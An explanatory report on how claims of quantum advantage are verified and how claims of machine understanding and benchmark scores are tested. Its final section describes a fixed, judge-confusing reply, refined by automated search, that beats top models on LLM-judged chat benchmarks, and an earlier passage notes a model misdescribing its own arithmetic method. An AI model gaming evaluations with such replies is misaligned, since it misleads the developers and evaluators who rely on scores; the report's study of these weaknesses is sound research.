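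The team tested the explanation by moving some of the 314 T gates to random places in the first half of the circuit, without regard to the checks. This left the total number of T gates, which IBM had emphasised, unchanged. Moving 36 gates raised the width from 39 to 54, which multiplies the memory needed by about 33,000. Qiu and colleagues' program could no longer handle the circuit once six had been moved.

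### A conflict, but not a law

It would be easy to conclude that better checks always make a circuit easier to simulate, but Qiu and colleagues give several counterexamples.

The number of checks does not determine how much room there is for T gates. Checks that each measure Z on one qubit allow a T gate on any qubit at the point where they act, however many checks there are, while a single check that measures X on every qubit allows none. Room for many T gates does not have to weaken the certificate, since some circuits have arbitrarily many and lose no certified fidelity. Some circuits with no room for early T gates can have arbitrarily large width, but they are easy to simulate in another way, so a large width does not prove that a circuit is hard to simulate.

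The team generated random circuits with 32 to 64 qubits, added checks with IBM's public software, and found that the room left for T gates depended heavily on the circuit's shape. When there were half as many layers as qubits, the checks did not reach the first half of the circuit, so T gates could go anywhere in it. With 64 qubits and 64 layers, only 6% of the places in the first half were left, but T gates there were still about as independent as 64 qubits allow. With 1.5 times as many layers as qubits, 59 out of 60 circuits had no room in the first half. The ring version, which has slightly more layers than qubits, behaved like this last group.

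In the circuits IBM ran, making the output checkable conflicts with making the circuit hard to simulate classically, but nobody has shown that this conflict is unavoidable. Before running a circuit, a designer can calculate the number of independent early T gates and the early entanglement. Both indicate how hard the circuit is to simulate classically better than the total number of T gates does.

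### The revised circuit

On 10 November 2026, within a week of Qiu and colleagues submitting their samples of the ring version, IBM's team posted a new 64-qubit circuit designed to resist this kind of attack. Of the 35 T gates in its first 35 layers, 34 are independent, compared with one in the first half of the previous circuit.

| | July version | Ring version | Revised version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
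| Data qubits | 70 | 64 | 64 |
| Check qubits or checks | 27 | 12 | 7 |
| Certified fidelity | 0.284 | 0.349 | 0.162 |
| Entries in the largest table | 2³⁵ | 2³⁶ | 2⁶¹ |

The best order Qiu and colleagues found for the revised circuit has a width of 61. A table of that size would take up about 18,000 petabytes, far more than their method can handle. The revision also cut the fidelity bound by more than half. Matching the lower fidelity makes simulation easier by a factor of about two, but this is tiny compared with the 33-million-fold increase in memory, so the revision was worthwhile against this method.

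As of 24 November, Qiu and colleagues still could not solve the revised circuit with their methods. They suggest trying tree-like orders of computation, breaking up the early T gates into Clifford terms, and using approximate methods with certificates. Two weeks without a solution is weak evidence that the circuit is hard, because the previous two versions also seemed out of reach at first. Qiu and colleagues also warn that two circuits with different checks are not enough to establish how much fidelity a designer has to give up for each early T gate.

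### The Quantum Advantage Tracker

IBM and several other organisations launched the Quantum Advantage Tracker in late 2025. Its *Benchmarking quantum advantage* describes a quantum advantage as a hypothesis that experiments can falsify. The site accepts three kinds of problem. In the first, the task is to estimate the average result of a measurement, with error bars. In the second, it is to find an upper limit on the lowest energy of a physical system. The third kind has a known answer or another result that a classical computer can check efficiently.

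Anyone can submit a quantum or classical result to the Quantum Advantage Tracker through the software platform GitHub. The tracker's *Submit your quantum advantage candidate* requires a description of the method, supporting evidence, the hardware and the running time. A new problem also needs the circuit files and an explanation of why it isn't trivial. Independent reviewers discuss the submission in public and can ask for a comparison with another classical method. An accepted problem becomes an "active candidate" if quantum computers currently seem to be ahead, or a "baseline benchmark" if it is mainly useful for comparison. If a classical method later catches up, the problem becomes a "superseded candidate".

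These labels are more modest than the announcements. In a July press release, IBM said the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era", while the tracker listed the same work among its active candidates. PostQuantum, an industry blog, thought the advances in verification were real but questioned whether they justified declaring an era.

The tracker has made the exchange between the two sides much faster. About two years passed before a classical program drew independent samples from Google's 2019 circuits, but less than two months passed before one did so for the ring version. Rivals had the exact circuits and samples from the start, and Qiu and colleagues built their program on code that Renaud had released through the tracker. The classical entries have also become easier to check. Qiu and colleagues published their samples, code and the data from their 64 audits, so others can test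 their claimed fidelity in the same way as the quantum team's.

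## Checks by a second quantum machine or by the answer itself

Random circuit sampling and its variants return strings, which are hard to compare. If two perfect 53-qubit samplers each returned a million strings from the same circuit, they would almost certainly have none in common. Other experiments run a circuit many times to estimate the average of an observable, a measured quantity such as the magnetisation of a simulated magnet. Two accurate estimates of the same average have to agree, so a second method or machine can check the first. Their agreement is weaker evidence if the two estimates share assumptions or sources of error.

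### Error mitigation on a single machine

Noise usually pulls these averages towards zero. Error mitigation estimates the noiseless average from noisy runs, without correcting any individual run. One method, zero-noise extrapolation, deliberately increases the noise and uses the change in the average to estimate its value at zero noise. The estimate depends on which curve the experimenters assume. Suppose an average is 0.4 at the normal noise level and 0.2 at twice that level. An exponential curve through these points gives a noiseless average of 0.4²/0.2 = 0.8, while a straight line gives 0.6.

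In probabilistic error cancellation, which needs no such curve, the experimenters measure the noise in each layer of gates, then insert random extra gates and give some runs a negative weight, so that the noise cancels on average. If each of 1,000 gates flips a relevant bit 0.1% of the time, reaching a given precision takes about 55 times as many runs as it would without noise. With 2,000 such gates, it takes about 3,000 times as many. The result is unbiased only if the noise model is right, and that model is based on measurements of the same machine whose answer it corrects.

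In 2023 IBM used a 127-qubit chip and extrapolation to simulate a magnet that receives regular kicks. In each step, every qubit rotates by the same angle and then 144 pairs of neighbouring qubits interact (*CT-bMPS*, 2026). At angles of 0 and 90 degrees all the gates are Clifford gates, so the right answer is easy to calculate. Between those angles, the deepest circuits were beyond exact classical simulation. IBM presented the results as evidence of "utility", a weaker claim than advantage.

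Within weeks, researchers using approximate classical methods had reproduced the results on a laptop in less time than the quantum computer had needed, according to the newsletter Quantum Pirates, in *IBM Quantum advantage, Claude cracks HAWK PQC* (2026). The chip's layout helped them. Its 127 qubits are joined by 144 links, and a network of that size without loops has 126, so the chip has only 18 independent loops, each 12 qubits long. A method called belief propagation treats a tensor network as if it had no loops, which causes little error when the loops are few and long. *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) notes that nobody had studied this lattice before. Few people had therefore tried to design a method for it, so the failure of existing methods was weak evidence that the problem was hard.

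The classical results broadly agreed with IBM's, so the claim that the machine had run the computation correctly held up better than any claim that the computation was hard for classical computers. The same was later true of doped Clifford sampling. *QSim-Arena* (2026) lists several other simulation claims that better classical methods have narrowed, including one based on up to 567 qubits on a different type of quantum machine.

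### Qedma's simulated magnet

In July 2026 the Israeli company Qedma, working with IBM and others, reported a harder magnet simulation. *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation* (Leviatan, Watad et al., 2026) describes simulations of magnets of 51 and 74 qubits under a repeating cycle of pulses. The magnetisation oscillated with a period of about four cycles. The team wanted to know whether this oscillation would survive in a very large magnet, which exact simulations of up to 35 qubits could not settle.

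For the 51-qubit magnet, the evidence changes with the number of cycles:

- Up to about cycle 11, error cancellation agrees with classical calculations that have converged, meaning that more computation no longer changes their answer.
- Up to cycle 16, error cancellation is still affordable, and extrapolation agrees with it.
- From there to cycle 30, the results come from extrapolation alone.

At selected cycles, two of Quantinuum's machines gave the same values as IBM's within statistical error. This is the best check of the four. Quantinuum's charged atoms have different noise from IBM's superconducting circuits, and on Quantinuum's machines the team used a simpler extrapolation that needed no noise model, so a mistake in one machine's noise model would not produce the same wrong value on the other. But nobody repeated the 74-qubit simulation on a second type of machine.

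The classical methods failed in different ways. Two versions of a tensor-network calculation diverged after about 12 cycles, and the magnetisation then drifted above the level where it should have settled. Another method kept about 10¹² Pauli operators and ran on 12,888 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer, but two versions of it diverged after seven cycles. For 21 qubits, this method recovered the oscillation only when it kept 10–20% of all 4²¹ operators. For 51 qubits, the same share would be around 10³⁰ operators.

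A third method gave curves that looked like the quantum results for 51 qubits. Leviatan and colleagues rejected it because it had not converged and because a correction fitted to small magnets failed at 74 qubits. They also objected that its oscillations did not shrink steadily with size, unlike those in the exact and quantum data. This last objection is partly circular, because it uses the quantum data to judge a method that could have tested those data.

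The physical conclusion relies heavily on the two unchecked lattice sizes. Using only the exact simulations, the team estimated the oscillation's size in an infinitely large magnet at 0.0073, with a 68% interval from −0.0037 to 0.012. Adding the 51- and 74-qubit results gave a narrower interval, from 0.0081 to 0.011, which excludes zero. This estimate assumes a particular formula for how the oscillation shrinks, and it applies only to long, narrow lattices.

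Leviatan and colleagues claim that current classical methods can't reliably reproduce their results, and they invited others to try. They don't claim that their lead will grow with size. They accept that theory essentially rules out a lasting advantage from error mitigation, because the number of runs it needs grows too quickly.

### Algorithmiq's echo

The Italian company Algorithmiq and IBM tried to make the noise correction itself testable. Barron, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification*, measured an operator Loschmidt echo with 56 qubits and 1,488 two-qubit gates:

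1. Start from a random string and note whether 12 chosen qubits contain an even or odd number of 1s.
2. Run a circuit, rotate some of the qubits by a small angle δ, and run the circuit in reverse.
3. Count +1 if the 12 qubits still have the same parity and −1 otherwise, and average over many runs.

If δ is zero, the two halves cancel and the ideal average is exactly 1. The measured value at δ = 0 therefore shows how much the noise shrinks the signal. For example, if the device gives 0.5 without the rotation and 0.3 with it, the corrected value is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This assumes that noise shrinks both signals by the same factor.

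Experimenters usually test such assumptions on smaller or simpler circuits, but Barron and colleagues point out that noise may affect those circuits differently. They therefore kept the hard circuit and changed the noise, by slowing the gates, using a second IBM processor and adding two kinds of artificial noise. The uncorrected signals varied by a factor of two across the five settings, while the corrected ones stayed within 0.03 of each other.

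That rules out many errors, but all five settings would still agree if they shared the same bias. There is some reason to suspect a shared bias, because the method slightly overestimated the signal on shallow circuits with known answers. The team also has an error-cancellation method that gives error bounds, but ran it only on circuits that classical computers could still check.

Two classical methods agreed with the quantum results at opposite ends of the range of circuits and disagreed in the middle. IBM (2026) says that, eight months after the problem went public, no classical method had produced reliable results across the full range. "Full" matters here. By May 2026 the Quantum Advantage Tracker had these entries for earlier circuits of the same type:

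| Circuit | Quantum, corrected | Monte Carlo on a laptop | Tensor network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 49 qubits, 648 gates | 0.824 | 0.808 | 0.822 |
| 49 qubits, 1,296 gates | 0.649 to 0.662 | 0.619 | 0.882 |
| 70 qubits, 1,872 gates | 0.673 | 0.614 | 0.874 |

The laptop took about half an hour for the largest circuit, less than half the quantum running time. Its result differs from the quantum one by 0.06, and it is unclear which is closer to the correct value. Entries in this category of the tracker are supposed to include provable error bounds, but none of these does.

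Nobody appears to have reproduced the full Qedma or Algorithmiq results classically. In August, *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models'* (2026) overturned a different claim made with an IBM processor. The quantum run had taken 166 seconds, 36 times faster than earlier classical work, but the new classical program was faster than the quantum processor. According to PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a "Quantum Advantage Era." The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026), Hangleiter thinks the Qedma and Algorithmiq papers amount to saying that their results seem hard to simulate, and he considers that appropriate.

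### Google's "verifiable" measurement

In October 2025 Google announced that it had measured out-of-time-order correlators (OTOCs), which track how a disturbance spreads through a quantum system. The device runs a random circuit, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures a second qubit. If the disturbance has not reached the second qubit, the reversal returns that qubit exactly to its starting state. To measure Google's main quantity, OTOC⁽²⁾, the device runs this sequence twice, with an operation on the second qubit in between.

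Repeating the echo makes the result harder to compute. The circuit turns the disturbance into a sum of Pauli operators, whose squared coefficients add up to 1. Averaged over all starting states, the single echo is a sum of these squares, each with a plus or minus sign. A program can therefore estimate it by picking operators at random, with the squares as probabilities, and averaging their signs. OTOC⁽²⁾ also contains products of different coefficients, which can reinforce or cancel one another, and this sampling misses them.

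According to The Quantum Insider's *Google Quantum AI Shows 13,000× Speedup Over World's Fastest Supercomputer*, classical programs reproduced 40-qubit versions after days on GPUs. The 65-qubit version took the quantum processor 2.1 hours per dataset, and Google's team estimated that the Frontier supercomputer would need 3.2 years. Like the 10,000-year estimate from 2019, this figure applies only to the classical methods the team considered.

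Google called the result verifiable because another quantum computer of similar quality could measure the same number. At the time, no one else had made this check. When Aaronson discussed the experiment in July 2026, he mentioned no repetition on another machine.

Even if a second team reproduced the result, the two experiments would still share some possible sources of error. If both teams use the same circuit files, a wrong angle in the files gives both the same wrong answer. If both correct for noise by dividing by a reference signal, their results can have the same bias. Two superconducting chips may also have similar faults, such as qubits that leave the 0 and 1 states. And a second team that knows the published value may keep recalibrating until it gets that value, unless it fixes its procedure in advance.

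Measurements on real materials would avoid most of these problems because they don't depend on the computer's circuit files or noise correction. Barron and colleagues expect such measurements to become another way to validate quantum simulations. But the computer simulates a simplified model of the material, so a disagreement could mean that either the machine or the model is wrong.

Agreement between machines also isn't evidence that the problem is hard for classical computers. *An efficient classical algorithm for OTOCs in chaotic quantum dynamics* (Liu, Quek and colleagues, November 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for both the single echo and OTOC⁽²⁾ in typical circuits on a line of qubits. The method relies on chaos, which was supposed to make the problem hard, to suppress the smaller terms in the calculation. *A provably efficient classical algorithm for simulating OTOC⁽¹⁾ in 1D*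 (2026) addresses the single echo, also on a line. Google's qubits form a two-dimensional grid, and Liu and colleagues say that case remains open.

### Tests based on cryptography

A customer without a quantum computer can't repeat a measurement on a second one. A proof of quantumness is a test that such a customer can give to an untrusted device. The customer, acting as verifier, publishes a function f for which every output has exactly two inputs. Anyone can compute f, but finding two inputs with the same output should be infeasible without a secret key that only the verifier has. The test then works as follows:

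1. The device prepares a combination of all possible inputs, computes f on it, measures the output y and reports it. Its qubits are now in an equal combination of the two inputs, x₀ and x₁, that give y.
2. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads, the device must return x₀ or x₁. On tails, it must return a string that has 1s at an even number of the positions where x₀ and x₁ differ.
3. The verifier uses the secret key to find both inputs and check the answer.

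For example, 011 and 110 differ in the first and third positions, so 010, 101 and 111 are valid answers on tails. The verifier rejects 000 because it would be valid for any pair. A quantum computer finds a valid string by applying one more gate to each qubit. The contributions of x₀ and x₁ then interfere and cancel for every invalid string.

A classical program can choose an input first and compute y from it, so it always passes on heads. On tails it can guess and be right half the time, for an overall pass rate of 75%. It can't do much better. A tester could save the program's memory after it reports y, ask for the heads answer, then restore the memory and ask for the tails answer. If the program passes these with probabilities p and q, it gets both right with probability at least p + q − 1. For suitable functions, getting both right noticeably more than half the time would break the cryptography,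 so p + q can be at most about 1.5, an average of 75%. Nobody can save and restore the quantum device's state like this, so it can pass both kinds of question without revealing both inputs.

The verifier needs no noise model or information about the device, but the test requires a large computation. The function must be large enough that no classical computer can find a matching pair of inputs, and the device must do all of the function's arithmetic on qubits with few errors. The test therefore needs resources comparable to those for factoring. PostQuantum cites a 2025 estimate that breaking a standard 2,048-bit encryption key would take about 1,400 error-corrected qubits, billions of operations and close to a million physical qubits. Hangleiter expects the next generation of machines to have 100 error-corrected qubits and run up to a million operations. Experimenters have run small versions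 of the test, but with functions that an ordinary computer can break.

The usual functions rely on learning with errors, the problem of solving linear equations whose right-hand sides contain small random errors. Its hardness is an assumption, and work in 2026 challenged some cryptographic assumptions. Quantum Pirates reports that Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to find an attack that halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. HAWK relies on a different problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), so this attack does not break learning with errors.

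Proofs of quantumness are less exposed to future attacks than encryption. Someone can record an encrypted message today and decrypt it decades later, but a dishonest vendor must already know an attack on the day of the test to fake a proof. The vendor could still have a secret attack, and that risk is harder to dismiss now that an AI model can find an attack like the one on HAWK in about 60 hours of largely autonomous work.

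*Experimentally Testable Quantum Advantage in Shallow Circuits* (Bharti and Cabello, 2026) proposes a 99-qubit test that needs no unproven assumption about computational hardness. It uses a game in which three players each receive a bit and answer with a bit. Without communication, classical players win at most 75% of rounds, while players who share entangled qubits can always win. To limit communication on a single chip, the device moves each player's qubit to one of 17 random sites before it receives the input bits, and the competing classical circuit is allowed only a few layers of gates. With one layer of two-input gates, that circuit wins at most 0.75 + 0.25 × 6/17, or 83.8%, of rounds. A device that won 96% of 156 rounds would beat that limit with 99% confidence. The bound is proved, but it excludes only very shallow classical circuits, and somewhat deeper ones win every round. The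 paper estimates how real hardware would score but reports no measured results.

### Certified randomness

Certified randomness uses a different safeguard, a time limit. A customer sends the vendor a fresh random circuit and requires output strings within seconds. Later, a supercomputer computes the XEB for some of the circuits. If the score is high and nobody could have simulated the circuits in time, the strings probably came from quantum measurements and contain new randomness. In 2025 JPMorganChase, Quantinuum and academic partners reported such an experiment on the 56-qubit H2. The circuits were shallow enough for supercomputers to score directly, so the experiment avoided the extrapolation that critics object to in other sampling experiments.

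The guarantee still holds only if the vendor's classical computers are below a stated power and the vendor doesn't have a much faster way to simulate or spoof the circuits. The customer must also choose circuits that the vendor can't predict. The circuits must be too hard for anyone to simulate in seconds but easy enough to score afterwards, which leaves a narrow range. A faster simulator speeds up scoring, but it also helps a dishonest vendor answer in time.

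### Answers that anyone can check

Anyone can confirm that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051 by multiplying them. This check does not depend on a noise model, a second quantum computer or a cryptographic assumption. It works even if the vendor is dishonest, and it stays fast as the numbers grow, since a laptop can multiply two primes of a thousand digits each almost instantly. That is why Hagar exempts factoring from his dilemma.

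The check also works even if the machine is very noisy. If only one run in 1,000 gives the right factors, the user can discard the other 999. With small numbers, however, discarding wrong answers helps a guesser just as much. A program that repeatedly picks one of the 24 primes below 90 at random will find a factor of 8,051 after 24 attempts on average. Early demonstrations that factored 15 and 21 had another problem, because their designers had used knowledge of the answer to simplify the circuits.

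A vendor could not realistically guess the factors of a large number, but correct factors do not show how the vendor found them. The vendor might have started with the primes and multiplied them. A customer can prevent this by choosing two secret primes and sending only their product. Correct factors then show that the vendor factored the number, but they are evidence of a quantum computer only if no classical program could have factored it in the time available.

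Nobody has proved that factoring is hard for classical computers. Hangleiter considers the theoretical evidence that nearly perfect random circuit sampling is hard to be about as strong as the evidence for factoring. Factoring's advantage over sampling is therefore that anyone can check the execution claim by multiplying the factors. The hardness claim still depends on people having looked for a fast classical method without finding one. A computer-checked mathematical proof has a similar limit, because the check confirms the theorem without showing how anyone found the proof.

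## What a claim of machine understanding asserts

A right answer doesn't show how an AI system found it, just as correct factors don't show how a computer found them. People use "understanding" both for getting answers right and for the process behind them.

Most of these claims concern language models, programs that predict the next word or word fragment of a text. A model's training data is a huge collection of text, including much of the web. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to improve the model's predictions. Nobody programs the rules of grammar or arithmetic into the model. To measure what a trained model can do, researchers use benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

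When a model processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability is the study of how these activations lead to the output. A feature is a pattern in the activations that corresponds to something in the text, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. To look for a feature, researchers can train a probe, a small separate program that predicts from the activations whether the feature is present. The simplest type, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold.

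### Two claims about addition

A capability claim is about what a system can do, inferred from its behaviour. A mechanism claim is about what the system represents or computes internally. For example, "Claude 3.5 Haiku can add any two whole numbers below 100" is a capability claim about a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. There are only 10,000 such pairs, so anyone can test them all. If every answer is right, the model can't have spoofed the test, because the claim was only that it gives the right sums. Spoofing becomes possible when the claim goes beyond the tested cases, for example to numbers of any length.

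*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) makes a mechanism claim about the same skill. When the model computes 36 + 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another determines from the last digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the model's answer. The team also tested whether these features affect the output, using an academic citation in which predicting the year of publication amounts to adding the journal's volume number, 36, to 1959. When they replaced the "6 + 9" features with "9 + 9" features, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

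When asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The team found that it had used a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's own account is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism claim, even if the answer is right and the method it describes would work.

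Other researchers describe the mechanism differently. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a "bag of heuristics" in several models, a set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark) proposes that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add them by a kind of rotation. Both accounts may be partly right, because a model can run several methods in parallel. The dispute doesn't affect the capability claim, since the researchers agree that the models get the sums right.

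### Understanding as reliable behaviour

On one account, a system understands a subject if it uses information about that subject appropriately across many tasks. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls this functional understanding. The best argument for this account is that people already judge one another this way, as when teachers grade students on their answers without examining their brains. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) ask a question that supports it in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*: if statistical correlations gave a model abilities equivalent to human understanding, would it still make sense to call those correlations "spurious"? On this view, correct answers to varied and unfamiliar problems count as evidence of understanding, especially if the problems are designed to defeat shortcuts.

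The classic objection is Blockhead, an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It gives intelligent replies by looking each one up in an enormous table. Behaviour can rule out such a table in practice, though. There are about 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, far more than a model with trillions of weights could memorise, so a model that adds randomly chosen pairs correctly must be doing something else. But it could still be using shortcuts that fail on some untested kinds of problem. The behavioural account therefore has to specify how wide a range of cases is enough.

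### Understanding as the right mechanism

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, define understanding as a grasp of how things are connected, distinguish three levels of it, and look for internal structures that could provide it. Their best argument is that two systems can behave alike on familiar cases for different reasons, and those reasons determine how they behave on new ones.

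The first is conceptual understanding, in which one feature unites many descriptions of the same thing. Such a feature should respond to all of those descriptions, respond most strongly only to that thing, and change the output when researchers alter it. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet that passed all three tests. It responded to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in different languages, and when the researchers fixed the feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

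At the second level, a model keeps track of facts, including ones that change. The main example is a small model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without seeing the board or the rules. One move in Othello can flip many discs, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square. 64 linear probes, one per square, could still read the position from the model's activations almost perfectly. When researchers altered the model's representation of a disc, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Earlier linear probes had failed because they classified discs as black or white, while the model represented discs as belonging to the player about to move or the opponent. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers chose the wrong categories.

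The third level is principled understanding, in which a general procedure replaces memorised cases. Another small model learned addition modulo 113, where totals wrap around after 112, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. At first it memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new ones rose to nearly 100%. Researchers found that it had learned to treat numbers as angles. For numbers a and b, it rates each possible answer c by combining terms of the form

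cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five different values of k. Every term equals 1 for the right answer. To see why one value of k isn't enough, take k = 1, for which an answer that is off by one gets 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. For k = 40 that answer gets only −0.61, but an answer that is off by 17 gets 0.99. The k = 1 term gives this second wrong answer only 0.59, so the right answer has the highest total.

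This is good evidence of a general method, but the Othello and modular addition models were small and did only one task. Beckmann and Queloz describe larger models as a "motley mix" of general procedures, shortcuts and memorised text, all running at once. In one study of logic problems, researchers found a circuit (a group of components that together perform a computation) that handled logical form correctly. The model was still less likely to accept valid arguments with implausible premises, because other mechanisms outweighed the circuit. So finding the right mechanism doesn't show that a particular answer came from it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest evidence for claims about machine cognition shows that a model causally uses its internal information, but such evidence is scarce.

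### Why some people accept neither

Some critics surveyed by Mitchell and Krakauer argue that training on text teaches a model the form of language but not its meaning. People know what a tickle is because they have bodies, whereas a language model can only connect the word to other words. Another critic compares these models to libraries or encyclopedias, which contain knowledge but don't understand it.

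This objection is strongest for words that refer to sensations and weaker for addition, where it is unclear what a body would contribute. Some researchers reply that a word gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which a model can learn from text. The bridge feature also responds to pictures, so the model connects words to more than other words, although a picture of a bridge is not an experience of one.

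Critics differ in what would change their minds. Some want evidence of mental models of the world that include cause and effect, which interpretability research could in principle supply. Others think it is a category error to ask whether a language model understands, so no test score or circuit found inside a model would persuade them. In a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers, 51% agreed that a model trained only on text could in principle understand language in some non-trivial sense, and 49% disagreed. The dispute has continued, with *Six misconceptions about large language models* attributing functional understanding to models but not the human, embodied kind. Better tests can help to decide whether a model meets the behavioural or the mechanistic account, but they can't decide whether meeting either account counts as understanding.

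### A target without an exact definition

None of the authors cited here compares tests of quantum advantage with tests of machine understanding, so the comparison is original to this report. Mitchell and Krakauer come closest when they remark that critics have long faulted quantum mechanics for providing effective calculations without conceptual understanding, but their remark is about the theory, not quantum advantage experiments.

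One large difference is that a random circuit assigns an exact probability to every string. Physicists disagreed about how to test the experiments, but XEB and fidelity both have formulas, so theorists could calculate when the two would diverge. "Mathematical reasoning" has no formula, so nobody can calculate how far a benchmark score diverges from it.

Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) breaks a benchmark down into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a popular mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the correct ones. The metric is precise, but it doesn't show how well the task represents the phenomenon.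 Word problems also test reading and arithmetic, for example, so a model could fail one even if its reasoning is sound.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but the reviewers judged nearly half of these definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed one. Just over half came with any evidence of construct validity. These figures are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately. Despite these gaps, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities.

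Even without an exact definition of an ability, researchers can support a test's construct validity by checking that its results correlate with those of other tests of the same ability and not with those of tests of different abilities. This evidence is weaker if the tests share structure. About 43% of the benchmarks reused data from existing ones, so the results of two benchmarks may correlate because they contain the same questions.

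Exams written for people may also fail to measure a model's understanding. An examiner can infer from a few questions that a student understands a concept because people tend to misunderstand concepts in familiar ways, and the questions catch those mistakes. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that such exams are valid for a model only if it misunderstands concepts in the same ways as people do. The study found many cases in which models answered the key questions correctly but misunderstood the concept in ways a person would not. The XEB relies on a similar assumption, since it estimates fidelity only if the quantum device's errors are of the expected kind.

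### When a score implies a hardness claim

Reporting that a model answered 90% of a benchmark's questions correctly involves no equivalent of a hardness claim until someone adds that a model could not reach this score without understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that naming a benchmark "reading comprehension" or "commonsense reasoning" already presupposes this.

The Winograd Schema Challenge made the assumption more explicit. In an example from Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and "it" has to be either removed or repaired. A model must decide whether "it" means the tree or the roof. The choice was supposed to require commonsense knowledge, but researchers found statistical clues in the wording. On another benchmark, about the logic of arguments, BERT came close to human performance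 but did no better than chance once researchers removed clues such as the word "not".

The BERT result damages the original claim more than a quantum spoofer does. A spoofer is a separate program, so its success doesn't show that the quantum computer also took a shortcut. In the BERT study, the researchers gave the same model an altered test and showed that the model itself had relied on the clues.

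Claims that a test is hard to pass without understanding also have less theoretical support. Nobody has an argument comparable to complexity theory's reductions to show that a reading test requires understanding. Mitchell and Krakauer raise the possibility that every test contains correlations that very large models can use to get near-perfect scores.

### Models selected for their scores

Hangleiter's defence of the quantum experiments assumes that nature isn't trying to fool anyone, whereas people design spoofers to pass the test. Language models fit neither description well. They need not intend to deceive anyone, but training rewards whatever improves their predictions, and developers keep the methods that raise benchmark scores. Bean and colleagues warn that this selection can tailor methods to a popular benchmark even if developers act in good faith.

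Selection can raise a score without improving ability. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 500 questions, and each version has a 70% chance of getting each question right. If their mistakes are independent, their scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, and the best of the 20 will score about 74% on average. On fresh questions, that version would average about 70%. Experimenters who tune a quantum chip can introduce a similar bias, as Kalai and colleagues suspected of Google's calibration. With language models, however, developers build the system itself by optimising it against a score.

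AI researchers have one advantage over quantum experimenters, who disturb a quantum state when they measure it. They can record every activation in a language model, change one, and run the same input again. They can therefore test a claim about a mechanism directly instead of inferring the mechanism from a score. But the activations are hard to interpret, so Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's steps through a more interpretable replacement model that only approximates it, then checked the results by altering features in the original. They found the tracing satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

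## Benchmark scores as evidence of capability

Gao and colleagues used their spoofer to find out how little computation it takes to get a tenth of a quantum processor's XEB. One can also ask how little computation it takes to get a given score on an AI benchmark. A high score is good evidence of a skill if nobody can find a way to score well without it, but the score alone is very weak evidence if a program that ignores the questions does as well as the best models.

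### A fixed reply that beat the best models

Some chat benchmarks use a language model as the judge. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 compares the tested model's reply with a reference model's reply to each of 805 instructions and picks the better one. Developers like such benchmarks because they cost little to run and rank models much as human voters do.

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the instruction, in a benchmark where a judge compares replies. Replies containing only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. A reply formatted to confuse the judge about what it was comparing won 76.8%, and an automated search for a better opening raised this to 86.5%. The search used public instructions from outside the benchmark, so it didn't require access to the benchmark's own instructions.

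| Benchmark | Fixed reply | Best verified model at the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench | 9.55 out of 10 | 8.96 out of 10 |

The 86.5% win rate includes a correction for length, which AlpacaEval applies because judges tend to favour long replies. Without it, the fixed reply's win rate was 76.9%. The fixed reply was short, so a correction meant to prevent gaming through length raised the score of a reply that gamed the benchmark in another way.

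As a judge of ordinary replies, GPT-4 had agreed with the majority preference in a set of human annotations 69% of the time, compared with 66% for individual people. But this doesn't make it reliable against replies designed to fool it, just as the XEB can estimate an honest device's fidelity and still fail as a certificate. The fixed reply undermined its benchmark more than Gao and colleagues' spoofer undermined the XEB, because it beat every genuine competitor. But it is also much easier to catch, since anyone who reads two of the replies will see that they are identical.

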